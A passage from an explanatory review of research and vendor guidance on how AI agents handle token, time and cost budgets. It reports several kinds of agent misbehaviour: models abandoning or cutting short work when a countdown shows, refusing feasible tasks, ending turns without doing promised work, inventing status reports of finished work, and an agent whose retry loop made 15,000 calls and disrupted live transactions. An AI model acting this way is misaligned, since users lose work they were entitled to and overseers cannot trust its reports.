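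Liu and colleagues emphasise that an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 did as well as an agent with no tracker and a limit of 100. The first answered 12.8% of questions correctly at 6.8 cents per question, and the second answered 12.6% correctly at 9.9 cents. Much of the saving came from the lower limit. When both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker was more accurate but cost more, at 6.8 cents per question compared with 5.2.

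These experiments don't show how much the countdown contributed on its own, because the agents were also advised to start broadly and then narrow their search. The advice alone might have achieved part of the same gain. In the job negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues studied, one model did better with an urgent note that gave no time figure than with a countdown. A useful comparison would give one agent only the countdown and another only the advice.

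Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate harness, BATS, around the tracker. The agent keeps a checklist of what it has tried. When it proposes an answer, a model with a separate prompt checks that answer against each part of the question. If the answer fails, this model also considers the remaining budget and decides whether the agent should continue or try a different approach. Even after an answer passes, the harness starts new attempts until the budget runs out, and another model then chooses among the answers.

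With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions, improved in steps:

| Setup | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 12.6% |
| With the Budget Tracker | 14.6% |
| With planning and checking, stopping at the first answer that passes | 18.7% |
| Full BATS, continuing until the budget runs out | 24.6% |

The final step gave the largest gain, and it depends on the harness continuing to run instead of stopping. Full BATS cost about $1.10 and made about 87 searches per question, compared with roughly 10 cents and 14 searches for the ordinary agent.

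A fairer comparison is with running an ordinary agent several times and taking a majority vote on the answer. On a set of Chinese questions, BATS reached 37% for about 23 cents per question when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check, while the repeated runs needed more than 50 cents for a similar result. Budget-aware planning and checking can therefore make spending more efficient, but the jump from 12.6% to 24.6% is partly due to spending eleven times as much.

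Liu and colleagues noticed that models often underestimated how much they would use, which agrees with *BAGEN*.

### Putting a price on each search

The Budget Tracker's countdown applied to one question at a time. Dividing a budget among many questions is harder, because a search spent on an easy question may leave none for a difficult one later. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 questions and an imaginary budget of $10,000 for web searches, and varied the price of a search from $0 to $10,000.

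At $20 or less per search, the budget covered a search for every question. At $50, it covered 200 searches. Before each question, the prompt gave the price, the total budget, the number of questions answered and the number of searches made. One version also gave the number of searches remaining, which the model otherwise had to work out. After 80 searches at $50 each, for example, it would have spent $4,000 and could afford another 120.

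When the prompt stated the number remaining, most models searched less as the price rose, but they tended to exceed the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma3-27B and another version of Qwen3-30B often overspent even when searches cost more than $50, and Llama3.2-3B and Mistral3.1-24B hardly responded to the price. When the prompt left out the number remaining, no model controlled its spending.

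The missing calculation is short, and the prompt contained every figure needed for it. The models may have been unable to do it reliably, or they may not have tried. In the job negotiations, GPT-5.1-chat-latest similarly used the available information to estimate the remaining time only when instructed to. Wu and colleagues did not test a prompt that told models to calculate the remaining searches before deciding. Models still overspent when told how many searches remained, so arithmetic can't be the whole problem.

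Besides keeping within its budget, a model has to judge whether to search at all, because searching doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues had each model answer every question once without searching and once after a compulsory search. One set of 500 questions asked for a paragraph about a person, place or other subject. GPT-OSS-120B's first answer was inadequate for 350 of them, and searching moved 44% of those answers into a higher accuracy band. For the 150 questions it had answered well, searching moved 32% of the answers into a lower band. When the question was about "Sky Blue", the model first described the colour accurately. After a search, it wrote about a football club with that nickname and made several errors.

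The models were poor at saving their searches for the questions where searching helped most. At the tightest budgets, some could pick out the single best question to search on, but their choices became much worse as the budget grew. Mentioning cost in the prompt did not improve their choices overall. Most models gained slightly more from searching when cost wasn't mentioned, and Llama and Mistral gained much more.

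Wu and colleagues then used a small classifier to make the decision instead of relying on the model's written reasoning. They trained it on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a question, to predict whether the model would need help. When the budget allowed searches for 40% of the questions, the classifier raised Gemma's score on the same set from 0.67 to 0.71. It improved most models' scores at most budgets, though usually by only a few hundredths. The activations evidently contain some information about what a model knows that its own decisions don't reflect.

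But the comparison gave the classifier an advantage. It ranked all the questions before assigning any searches, while the model received the questions one at a time and its searches stopped counting once it reached the limit. Part of the classifier's gain may come from seeing all the questions in advance.

### Weighing the value of another step

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) splits the same choice into two judgments. A harness first estimates how uncertain the situation is, either from the model's confidence or with a trained predictor. The agent then receives this estimate and reasons about whether more information is worth gathering.

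Suppose a check costs $1 and would catch a mistake that costs $5. If the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, skipping the check has an expected cost of 50 cents, so the agent should skip it. At 40%, the expected cost is $2, so it should check. Ding and colleagues report that agents fail to make the best choice even in simple settings like this, whether they are prompted or trained with reinforcement learning. Giving agents an estimate of their chance of being wrong improves the balance between cost and performance. This supports the idea that agents overspend partly because they misjudge what they already know, a problem that an accurate count of remaining calls wouldn't correct.

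In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the harness uses a formula to choose which of several lines of reasoning to extend. The model rates the progress of each line, and the harness picks one with probability proportional to its rating raised to the power of 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget remaining. If two lines have ratings of 0.8 and 0.4, the higher-rated line has a 67% chance of selection at the start. With a quarter of the budget left, the power is 4 and the higher-rated line's chance rises to 94%. The search therefore starts broad and concentrates on the most promising line as the budget runs down.

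This experiment isolates the value of budget information better than the Budget Tracker study does. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a limit of 10 tool calls, the harness answered 30.9% of questions exactly correctly when it used the ratings alone, and 38.8% when it also adjusted them for the remaining budget. Repeated ordinary runs with a majority vote reached 26.8%. With the budget adjustment and only 5 calls, the harness reached 33.8%, slightly more than the 33.4% that repeated runs reached with 20.

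But the formula determined the spending, so the result shows only that the fraction of budget remaining is useful information. It doesn't show that a model would use it well. That may not matter to a developer who only wants to control costs.

### Managing money in a simulated business

Business simulations test spending over a much longer period, but their scores are hard to interpret as evidence about budgets. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated startup for a year, starting with $200,000. The agents managed employees and chose contracts while the payroll grew and some clients worked against them. Only three models consistently finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million and GLM-5 $1.21 million.

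An agent could lose money in this simulation by overspending, accepting a bad client or assigning work poorly. He et al. identify doing too much work in parallel as one cause of failure, which involves both budgeting and scheduling. We therefore can't tell from the final balance how well an agent handled its budget. The balance also excludes the cost of running the agent. GLM-5 achieved nearly the same result as Opus for about one-eleventh of that cost.

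*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) extended the idea to 500 simulated days and also tested several abilities together. The strongest agents wrote programs to forecast customer losses, the timing of payments and future cash under different scenarios. Such an agent doesn't have to judge its future spending from the text alone, but its forecast still depends on the assumptions it puts into the program.

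## Training models to keep to a budget

A countdown alone often doesn't keep an agent within its limit, so researchers have also trained models to keep to one. Early work trained models to answer a single question in a set number of tokens. Researchers have since trained agents to spread a budget across many steps or to work within a time limit.

### Controlling the length of reasoning

In 2025, a method called s1 used software outside the model to control the length of its reasoning. The software cut the reasoning off at the limit, and inserted the word "Wait" to make the model continue if it tried to finish early. The model didn't need to know the limit, but it often had to stop in the middle of an argument.

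Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained the model itself to follow a requested length. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with a target chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. They then used reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction therefore gets a reward of 0.7. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum and rewards shorter correct answers more.

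L1's average answer length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems but missed it by 20% to 40% on other subjects. Because these figures are based on averages, long and short answers partly cancel out, and a single answer could miss by much more. With targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1's accuracy was also 20 to 25 percentage points higher than s1's.

L1 was given its target once, in the prompt, and had no countdown, so it had to estimate from its own text how much it had written. It had therefore internalised a token budget in the sense this reference uses, at least on average. But the tests used targets of at most 3,600 tokens, and L1 had no tools to wait for.

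Developers of much larger models now use similar penalties. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples. Kimi K3's developers trained a separate model for each level of effort, with a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit, and combined these models into one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers used a penalty that grows steadily with cost.

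### Training against a clock

In January 2026, Ma and colleagues applied budget training to wall-clock time. They define a task's duration as the model's generation time plus the running time of its tools, added up over every round. By this definition, the speed of the tools can change which model is best.

Six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, played four text adventure games with an artificial delay after each move. Without a delay, the 8-billion-parameter model got the best scores in the game *Detective* at time limits of 50 to 120 seconds, because it could make more moves than the larger models. With a delay of about 50 seconds per move, the 32-billion-parameter model did best in all four games. The three smallest models did worse than the larger ones at every delay, even though they were faster.

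Suppose a small model takes one second to choose a move, a large one takes three, and both have 600 seconds. Without a delay, the small model makes 600 moves and the large one makes 200. With a 50-second delay per move, each completes 11 moves, so only the quality of the moves matters.

Ma and colleagues then built a benchmark, Timely-Eval, with three kinds of task: text games, machine-learning jobs in which the agent writes and runs training code, and ordinary reasoning questions. In the reasoning questions, the model can call a timer to check how much time has passed. They set the time limits for these questions by measuring how long the model took without a limit and multiplying that time by 0.75, 1, 2 or 3.

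Their training had two stages. They first fine-tuned a model on examples that finished within their limits. A much larger model with access to the timer wrote about a million of these for the reasoning questions. (Lin and colleagues also found in *BAGEN* that reinforcement learning needed fine-tuning first.) The second stage was reinforcement learning with these rewards:

- A late run earns nothing.
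- A wrong answer within the limit earns a small fixed reward.
- A correct answer within the limit earns the fixed reward, a reward for being correct and a bonus for using the time.

The bonus is proportional to sin(90° × time used / time allowed). It reaches 71% of its maximum when the agent has used half the time and 99% when it has used nine-tenths, so using the last tenth adds almost nothing. Ma and colleagues also multiplied the generation time by a factor before reporting it to the model, to imitate faster and slower computers.

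The table shows the percentage of reasoning questions that the 8-billion-parameter model finished on time when it had three-quarters of the time it takes without a limit. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Training | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3-8B | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning without time limits | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
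| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with time limits | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. The last stage, reinforcement learning with time limits, added nothing on MATH and 6.6 percentage points on AIME. The AIME percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests a test of 30 problems. If so, the 6.6 points represent two more on-time answers, which is weak support for the paper's conclusion that this stage made a notable difference.

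Some of the answers finished on time were wrong. On AIME, the fully trained model, TimelyLM-8B, finished 53% of problems on time but solved only 33%, compared with 27% for the original model. On MATH, nearly all of TimelyLM-8B's on-time answers were correct.

TimelyLM-8B's reasoning became much longer as its limit increased, while the length of the ordinary Qwen models' reasoning hardly changed. TimelyLM-8B also improved greatly in the other two kinds of task. For example, it averaged 27.5 in the game *Zork1*, compared with 2.3 for the original model. But all four test games were among the 16 training games, so the scores partly reflect practice. On the machine-learning jobs, extra time made little difference because the first few versions of the code usually determined the final result.

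### Sharing one budget across many steps

Lamb and colleagues trained agents to divide a single budget among many steps. They used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent carries out everyday tasks by writing Python code that operates simulated apps, such as music and payment services. The budget limited the number of steps, calls to the apps or tokens the model generated. They trained a separate version of the model for each kind of budget, and did the same for a budget of turns in BabyAI, a game in which an agent moves around a grid.

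The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent saw a countdown after every step. When the budget was in tokens, the agent also had to declare at the start of each step how many tokens the step would use, including its reasoning, and then keep to that number. After the step, it was told how many tokens it had actually used and how many remained.

The untrained 9-billion-parameter model received the same prompts and countdown, but this information alone was not enough, and it kept within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. With a generous budget of 36 steps, it completed only 37% of the tasks within the limit.

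Lamb and colleagues compared ten rewards that take the budget into account. The simplest effective one, Gate, gives 1 if the agent completes the task within its budget and 0 otherwise. A more elaborate one, Dual, subtracts two penalties from the reward for success:

reward = (1 if the task succeeds, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (spending / budget − 1) − price

Both penalties apply only to runs that exceed the budget, and neither can be more than 0.5. One of them changes during training, separately for each budget. It rises while agents exceed that budget in more than 5% of runs, and falls when they do so less often. Suppose an agent succeeds in 12 steps with a budget of 10 when this penalty is 0.3. It earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, where 0.1 is the other penalty.

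The two penalties have different effects because the training method compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt exceeds the budget, the fixed penalty is the same for all of them, so the model learns nothing from it. The other penalty still favours a run that used 12 steps over one that used 18.

To compare the rewards, Lamb and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded within each budget and how far each method fell short of the best one. The average shortfall was 2.9 percentage points for Dual, 3.3 for Gate and 7.6 for a method that cut off training runs at the limit. Neither Gate nor the cutoff method rewards a run that goes over the limit, but Gate lets the run continue, so the model can learn from what it did after overspending. A harsher version, Gate-Neg, gives a reward of −1 for overspending. Its agents generally kept within their budgets most often but completed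 fewer tasks, and their average shortfall was 6.0 points.

The small differences among the top methods may be due to chance, since Lamb and colleagues trained most methods only once. When they repeated the training for one of the weaker methods, the results differed by about ten points at some budgets.

Training changed how agents worked as well as when they stopped. Every model had instructions to save steps by putting several app calls into one block of code. A model trained only to complete tasks made about one call per step, but the models trained with Gate and Dual made about 1.9 when limited to 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when limited to 32. Limits on app calls had less effect, since the number of calls depended mainly on the difficulty of the task.

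The agents also handled budgets that were not used in training. The larger model was trained with six different limits on the number of steps, between 10 and 29, and tested with limits from 4 to 36. The better training methods kept their advantage over the untrained model on new limits both inside and outside the training range. For token budgets, the tests covered only new values inside the training range.

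The advantage also carried over to ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks with budgets of 2 to 14 steps. ASTRA has different tools and scenarios, but Lamb and colleagues gave it the same Python interface as AppWorld, so the agents could save steps the way they had already learned.

### Rewards for using time and rewards for saving it

These studies define good behaviour differently. The table shows the reward each scheme would give for a correct answer that uses 40% of the limit, the same answer at 95%, a correct answer at 110%, and a wrong answer at 40%. The Timely Machine row assumes a fixed reward of 0.1 and a maximum time bonus of 0.5. The two L1 rows assume a limit of 1,000 tokens and a weight of 0.0003. Linear-Cost, one of Lamb and colleagues' rewards, penalises spending from the first step.

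| Reward | Correct at 40% | Correct at 95% | Correct at 110% | Wrong at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely Machine | 1.39 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.10 |
| L1, exact length | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.18 |
| L1-Max | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Gate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Timely Machine and the exact version of L1 reward the slower agent more, L1-Max and Linear-Cost reward the faster one more, and Gate rewards both equally. Timely Machine rewards a slightly late correct answer less than an on-time wrong one, while the exact version of L1 rewards an answer 10% too long more than one 60% too short.

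Rewarding an agent for using its time makes sense only when more work would improve the result. A reward for elapsed time could also teach the agent to wait, because the clock keeps running while it does nothing. GPT-6 Astra sometimes waited in *AgentTime*, but those runs don't show how OpenAI trained it.

A time bonus does not always have this effect. In one example, TimelyLM-8B had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder. It checked the timer twice and answered after 1.36 seconds, giving up about 60% of the available bonus.

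Singh's *Interoception*, a student project at Stanford, suggests that rewarding a model for correctness can also undo good timing. Singh gave Qwen3-4B number puzzles with budgets of 1 to 40 seconds. The model reasoned in blocks of up to 128 tokens. After each block, it saw the elapsed and remaining time on a simulated clock, and it was told to answer when time was nearly up. Singh measured the correlation between the budget and the time the model took to answer.

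| Reward during training | Correct answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15% | 0.79 |
| Correctness only | 55% | −0.01 |
| Correctness × timing | 41% | 0.16 |
| Correctness + 0.15 × timing | 50% | −0.06 |
| Correctness + 0.30 × timing | 17% | 0.90 |

The untrained model took longer when it had more time. After training only for correctness, it no longer did, and it took on average more than four times its budget. Adding a timing reward either had too little effect or restored the timing but lowered accuracy. Singh tried six approaches, and none produced both good timing and high accuracy.

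Part of this conflict comes from the scoring, because Singh counted correct answers even when they were late. A model that ignored a ten-second budget could work for 40 seconds and still receive full credit, which put models that kept to the budget at a disadvantage. Lamb and colleagues counted only successes within the budget, and by that measure agents with budget-aware training did better than those trained only to succeed. The student project also tested one small model on one kind of puzzle, with a single run per setting. Singh cautions that one surprising result probably came from chance differences between runs.

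However, Ma and colleagues found a similar effect. Reinforcement learning without time limits removed most of the on-time gain on AIME and all of it on MATH. A developer who teaches a model to keep to deadlines and then trains it further on correctness alone may undo the deadline training.

### An internal sense of cost, or better use of a countdown?

A trained agent that keeps to its budget may have internalised the budget, or it may only have learned to make better use of a countdown.

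TimelyLM-8B seems to have learned the second. It called the timer on every reasoning question at the tightest limit, whereas the original model did so on 53% to 94%, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues also encouraged reliance on the timer by simulating computers of different speeds in training, which made it less useful for the model to memorise how many seconds its tokens take. That is sensible for a product that may run on various machines, but it discourages the model from developing an internal estimate of time.

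Lamb and colleagues say their agents had "internalised" budget awareness, but the agents could see the countdown throughout training and testing. They acknowledge that they did not test the parts of the prompt separately, so the results apply to the combination of training, countdown and advice. Without a countdown, an agent could still count its steps, but it would have to estimate its token use.

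*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) shows that a limit can affect a model permanently even when the prompt never states it. The researchers trained small reasoning models on mathematics with a hard cap on the length of each attempt. Attempts that reached the cap without an answer received no reward. They then tested the models with much higher caps. The table gives the percentage of AIME problems that one model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved before and after training with a cap of 8,000 tokens.

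| Tokens allowed in the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| After training | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |

The trained model did far better near the token cap used in training, but raising the cap much beyond that did not improve its results further. When allowed 64,000 tokens, it wrote about 6,200 on average, compared with 27,300 before training. The same pattern appeared in three model families.

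The models in *Budget Internalization* were trained with one unstated cap and learned to write short answers everywhere, whereas L1 was trained with many stated targets and learned to change its length to match them. Writing short answers everywhere is more like a habit than an awareness of token use, and the habit is hard to reverse. When Zavidnyi and colleagues inserted "Wait" up to four times to make a model trained with a 4,000-token cap continue, its AIME score with 64,000 tokens did not improve.

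The effect depends on how often attempts hit the cap and how the training treats those attempts. With easier mathematics problems, which a model can usually finish before the cap, the loss at 64,000 tokens shrank from 22 percentage points to 7. Asking the model for an answer when it reached the cap, instead of giving it nothing, removed most of the effect, but also most of the gain at 8,000 tokens.

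*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, August 2026) includes the kind of test that the agent studies lack. The researchers fed the elapsed time directly into Qwen2.5-3B's internal calculations as a number instead of giving it as text. The model then chose among four actions. For example, if the prompt said that stored data stayed valid for an hour, the model had to decide whether to reuse or refresh it.

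| Elapsed time supplied to the model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Correct time, through the hidden input | 93.1% |
| Zero, through the hidden input | 55.1% |
| Another example's time, through the hidden input | 33.2% |
| Correct time as text, after separate training on text | 98.9% |

The most informative test used wrong times. When a wrong time made a different action correct and that action was available, the model chose it in about 91% of cases. The model was clearly using the hidden number and had no independent estimate good enough to correct it.

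Training the model mattered more than supplying the time through a hidden input. Before training, the model scored about 37% both with and without a written timestamp. After training, written timestamps worked better than the hidden input. The skill was also fairly narrow. The model correctly answered 51% of questions purely about whether a usage quota had reset, which were not in its training data. Siavoshian and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the model tracks time by itself.

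Changing the generation speed would also test whether a trained agent follows a clock or has memorised a token count. Suppose an agent has practised with a 100-second limit at 60 tokens a second, and so usually writes up to 6,000 tokens. At 200 tokens a second, it could write 20,000 if it follows a clock, but would stop after 30 seconds if it had memorised the token count. *Realtime-Bench* would suit this experiment because a researcher can set how many tokens equal one simulated second. Ma and colleagues varied the speed during training but evaluated the Qwen3 models on a single hardware setup.

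Models seem to hold some information about the length of their answers in tokens. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations, to predict how many tokens an answer still had to go. For Llama-3.1-8B answering school mathematics questions, the probe's average error was 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the same typical value. A probe could also predict the total length before the model had written anything, though less accurately.

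The estimate can change as the answer develops. In Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. The model may have predicted that more work remained, or the probe may only have learned to associate the word with longer answers. Merzouk and colleagues also pushed Llama's activations along the direction the probe had found. The average answer ranged from 155 to 283 tokens, depending on which way and how strongly they pushed, compared with 227 without any push.

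This evidence doesn't show that models use such an estimate to plan. Pushing the activations can alter the length of an answer, but the experiment didn't test a push in a random direction for comparison. The answers were also at most 1,024 tokens long and involved no tools. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also found information about progress in the activations of reasoning models, but it became weaker in longer reasoning.

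A good internal estimate of remaining length would be only part of budget awareness, because it predicts how much more the model will write, which may be far more than the budget allows. To keep to the limit, the model would also have to compare the estimate with its remaining budget and change its plan if the estimate is too high. Merzouk and colleagues suggest disabling the internal activity that represents the estimate to find out whether the model normally uses it. The same experiment on an agent with a token budget but no countdown could show whether the agent overspends without that activity.

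## What deployed agents do when they see a limit

In many of the experiments with deadlines and call limits, a countdown helped agents make better use of their time and calls. But companies that run agents as products have also had models stop long before they needed to when they could see a limit. These companies also have to guard against agents that keep spending when they should have stopped.

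### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and "context anxiety"

Cognition, a software company, sells Devin, an agent that plans, writes and tests code. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how the company adapted Devin to a new Anthropic model. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had used that seemed to be aware of its own context window.

At least part of this awareness came from text that Anthropic's servers add to the model's input. According to Anthropic's documentation, a line at the start of every request gives the size of the context window, 200,000 tokens for Sonnet 4.5. After each tool call, another line gives a running total, such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". An agent can therefore have a countdown even if its developer never asked for one.

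As Sonnet 4.5 approached the limit of its context window, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. This is sensible when the window is nearly full, but the model also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it had plenty of room, a pattern Cognition named "context anxiety". Near the limit it wrote more notes to itself, and in some runs it spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem, which could make the shortage of tokens worse.

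Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that these wrong estimates were very precise. This is odd because Anthropic's servers were supplying an exact count, though that count may sometimes have been out of date. When a user sends a new message, the servers remove Sonnet 4.5's reasoning from earlier exchanges, which frees space. A model that relied on the last count before the removal would give an exact figure that was too low. Cognition doesn't say how it collected or checked the estimates, so there may be another explanation.

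Instructions to ignore the limit helped, but Cognition had to put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It then found a simpler fix. It switched to a version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic was testing with a one-million-token window, and capped conversations at 200,000 tokens. The table shows what the model would see after 180,000 tokens, assuming the stated size matches the available window.

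| Setup | Stated window | Stated room left | Room left before Devin's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary window | 200,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Larger window, use capped at 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 820,000 | 20,000 |

Cognition reports that the model behaved normally with the larger window. Devin's limit was the same in both setups, and the main difference was how much room the model appeared to have. This suggests that the model was responding to the stated window size. It also counts against the possibility that Sonnet 4.5 cut corners simply because it was handling a lot of text, since models tend to become less accurate as their context grows. If that were the cause, the larger window should have made no difference.

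To manage a limit, an agent has to estimate how much is left and then decide what to do about it. Sonnet 4.5 underestimated how much room it had. It may also have made poor decisions, by wrapping up when even its own low estimate left enough room to finish. Cognition's fix improved the model's work without making it better at managing a limit. With 820,000 tokens apparently available, the model has no reason to wrap up, even if it greatly underestimates how much is left.

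Cognition doesn't report a controlled comparison, or how often the model stopped early before and after the fix, or on which tasks. The rebuilt Devin was twice as fast and scored 12% better on the company's own tests, but those figures cover the whole rebuild. The larger window might also have changed more than the stated room left, if Anthropic ran that version of the model differently. A proper test would take one half-finished conversation, change only the stated room left, and count how often the model abandoned the task. Siavoshian and colleagues ran a similar test in *ChronoState*. They gave a model wrong elapsed times and found that its choices usually followed them.

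The fix also removes any warning that the harness is about to compact the conversation. A model that sees 820,000 tokens remaining has no reason to write down what it will need afterwards. Cognition could accept this because Devin already had its own summarising system. When the company tried relying on the model's notes instead, the notes left out important details and performance fell.

### Taking the countdown away

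Most of Anthropic's newer models don't receive the automatic count. According to Anthropic, the position in October 2026 was:

| Models | Context window | Automatic count |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 200,000 | Yes |
| Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | 1 million | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1 | 1 million | No |

The documentation doesn't explain the difference. Context anxiety may have been one reason for it, although the larger windows would already have eased the problem in some products. If a harness compacts conversations at 200,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 still sees about 800,000 remaining, which puts it in much the same position as Devin's model after Cognition's fix.

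A harness can also add its own countdown of the tokens remaining. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand over its work, or does less than the task needs. This happens most often when the model is shown a countdown. The guide advises developers to hide the count where possible, and otherwise to reassure the model that it has ample context and should continue.

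This advice concerns a different kind of limit from the one in the job negotiations that Sehgal and colleagues studied, so it need not conflict with their finding that several models made many more deals when they had a countdown. Those negotiations ended when the time ran out, but a session with a nearly full context window can continue if the harness compacts the conversation. An agent that hurries to finish such a session needlessly gives up useful work. If the harness can't compact the conversation, the reassurance is misleading, and the model's response breaks off when it reaches the limit.

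Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall decline as the context fills up, so an agent may sometimes be right to suggest a new session. The guide to Fable 5 describes such suggestions as rare but doesn't give a rate or report how often they were mistaken.

Agents also stop early for reasons unrelated to any limit. Late in a long session, Fable 5 sometimes ends its turn by saying something like "I'll now run X" without calling the tool, or asks for permission it doesn't need. Anthropic says that replying "continue" is enough to restart it. For unattended agents, its guide suggests an instruction to check the last paragraph before stopping and do any work promised there. The problem persists in newer models, since *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section headed "Finish the whole task" on turns that end before the work is done. So a developer who sees an agent stop near a limit can't assume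 that the limit was the cause.

Stopping early does more harm when the agent reports unfinished work as finished. In Anthropic's own tests, instructing Fable 5 to check every progress claim against a tool result nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. The guide gives no figures for this either.

### Budgets that a developer sets on purpose

Many of the models without an automatic count can still get a countdown if the developer sets a task budget. The budget covers the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Unlike a context window, it is meant to limit the model's total work, even if the harness compacts the conversation several times.

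Anthropic offers Fable 5 a countdown of its task budget but advises developers to hide the countdown of its remaining context. These positions are compatible because a developer who sets a task budget wants the agent to economise, while an agent that trims its work when the only limit is the context window is making a mistake. Still, a model that overreacts to one countdown might overreact to the other, and the documentation has no figures showing whether it does.

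Because resent text doesn't count against the budget again, the budget can understate how much text the provider charges for. The gap is small in Anthropic's example of a security audit, where the model used 19,000 tokens of a 100,000-token budget while the harness sent about 20,800 tokens of input. It grows quickly in longer runs. If an agent makes 50 requests and each adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation, the budget counts 250,000 tokens, but the harness resends about 6.1 million. Caching makes resent text cheaper, but an agent can stay well within its task budget and still cost much more than its developer expected.

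The countdown can also be wrong. Anthropic describes two mistakes that developers can make, with opposite effects:

- **Counting spending twice:** The servers work out the spending from the conversation that the harness resends. If the harness also subtracts that spending from the budget, the countdown falls too fast. After two requests in the audit, the model has used 11,800 tokens and should see 88,200 remaining. If the servers subtracted the same spending again, it would see 76,400.
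- **Forgetting earlier spending:** After the harness compacts a conversation, the servers have no record of what the agent spent before. The harness has to supply the remaining amount, or the countdown returns to the full budget. An agent that had used 90,000 of its 100,000 tokens would then appear to have all 100,000 left.

An agent that followed either countdown perfectly would still use the wrong number of tokens. The developer may not notice, because only the model sees the countdown. The servers' replies show how many tokens each request used but not how many remain in the budget, so the developer has to keep a separate total.

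An agent with a very small token budget may decline a task, cut it down drastically or stop early with a partial result. Anthropic gives the example of setting the minimum budget, 20,000 tokens, for a coding task that would take several hours. A user who doesn't know about the budget could easily mistake this behavior for a safety refusal or a lack of ability. In its documentation, Anthropic tells developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before changing anything else.

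Declining can be the right decision. An agent that uses 20,000 tokens on a job it can't finish may leave a half-edited program behind, while one that declines leaves the user free to offer a larger budget. But the agent has to forecast how much the task will need, and if its forecast is too high, it will turn down work it could have done. In *BAGEN*, models made the opposite mistake and kept predicting success late into runs that failed. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because it is easier to recognise that a budget is hopeless from the start than that a run is slowly going wrong. The models in *BAGEN* also only had to predict the outcome of a recorded run, not decide whether to start one.

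Anthropic recommends running typical tasks without a budget, recording how many tokens each uses, and starting with a budget that 99% of them stay below, then adjusting it. Most tasks would finish well under that budget, so it would mainly affect unusually long runs. A tighter budget could save more tokens but would also make the model cut back more of its work.

A model may exceed its task budget to avoid stopping mid-action, so Anthropic suggests combining the budget with the hard cap on the tokens a model can generate in one request. That cap limits each response but not the whole task. An agent that made 50 requests, each capped at 128,000 tokens, could generate 6.4 million tokens without exceeding the cap.

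### Agents that keep spending

A loop of many separate requests can become very expensive. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) recounts a case study from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report on AI security by the Google-owned firm Mandiant. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

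*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds that the agent was reconciling a ledger for a financial-services company when it came across a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking for help. Churchill blames the disruption to transactions on the agent's ability to change the company's billing databases directly.

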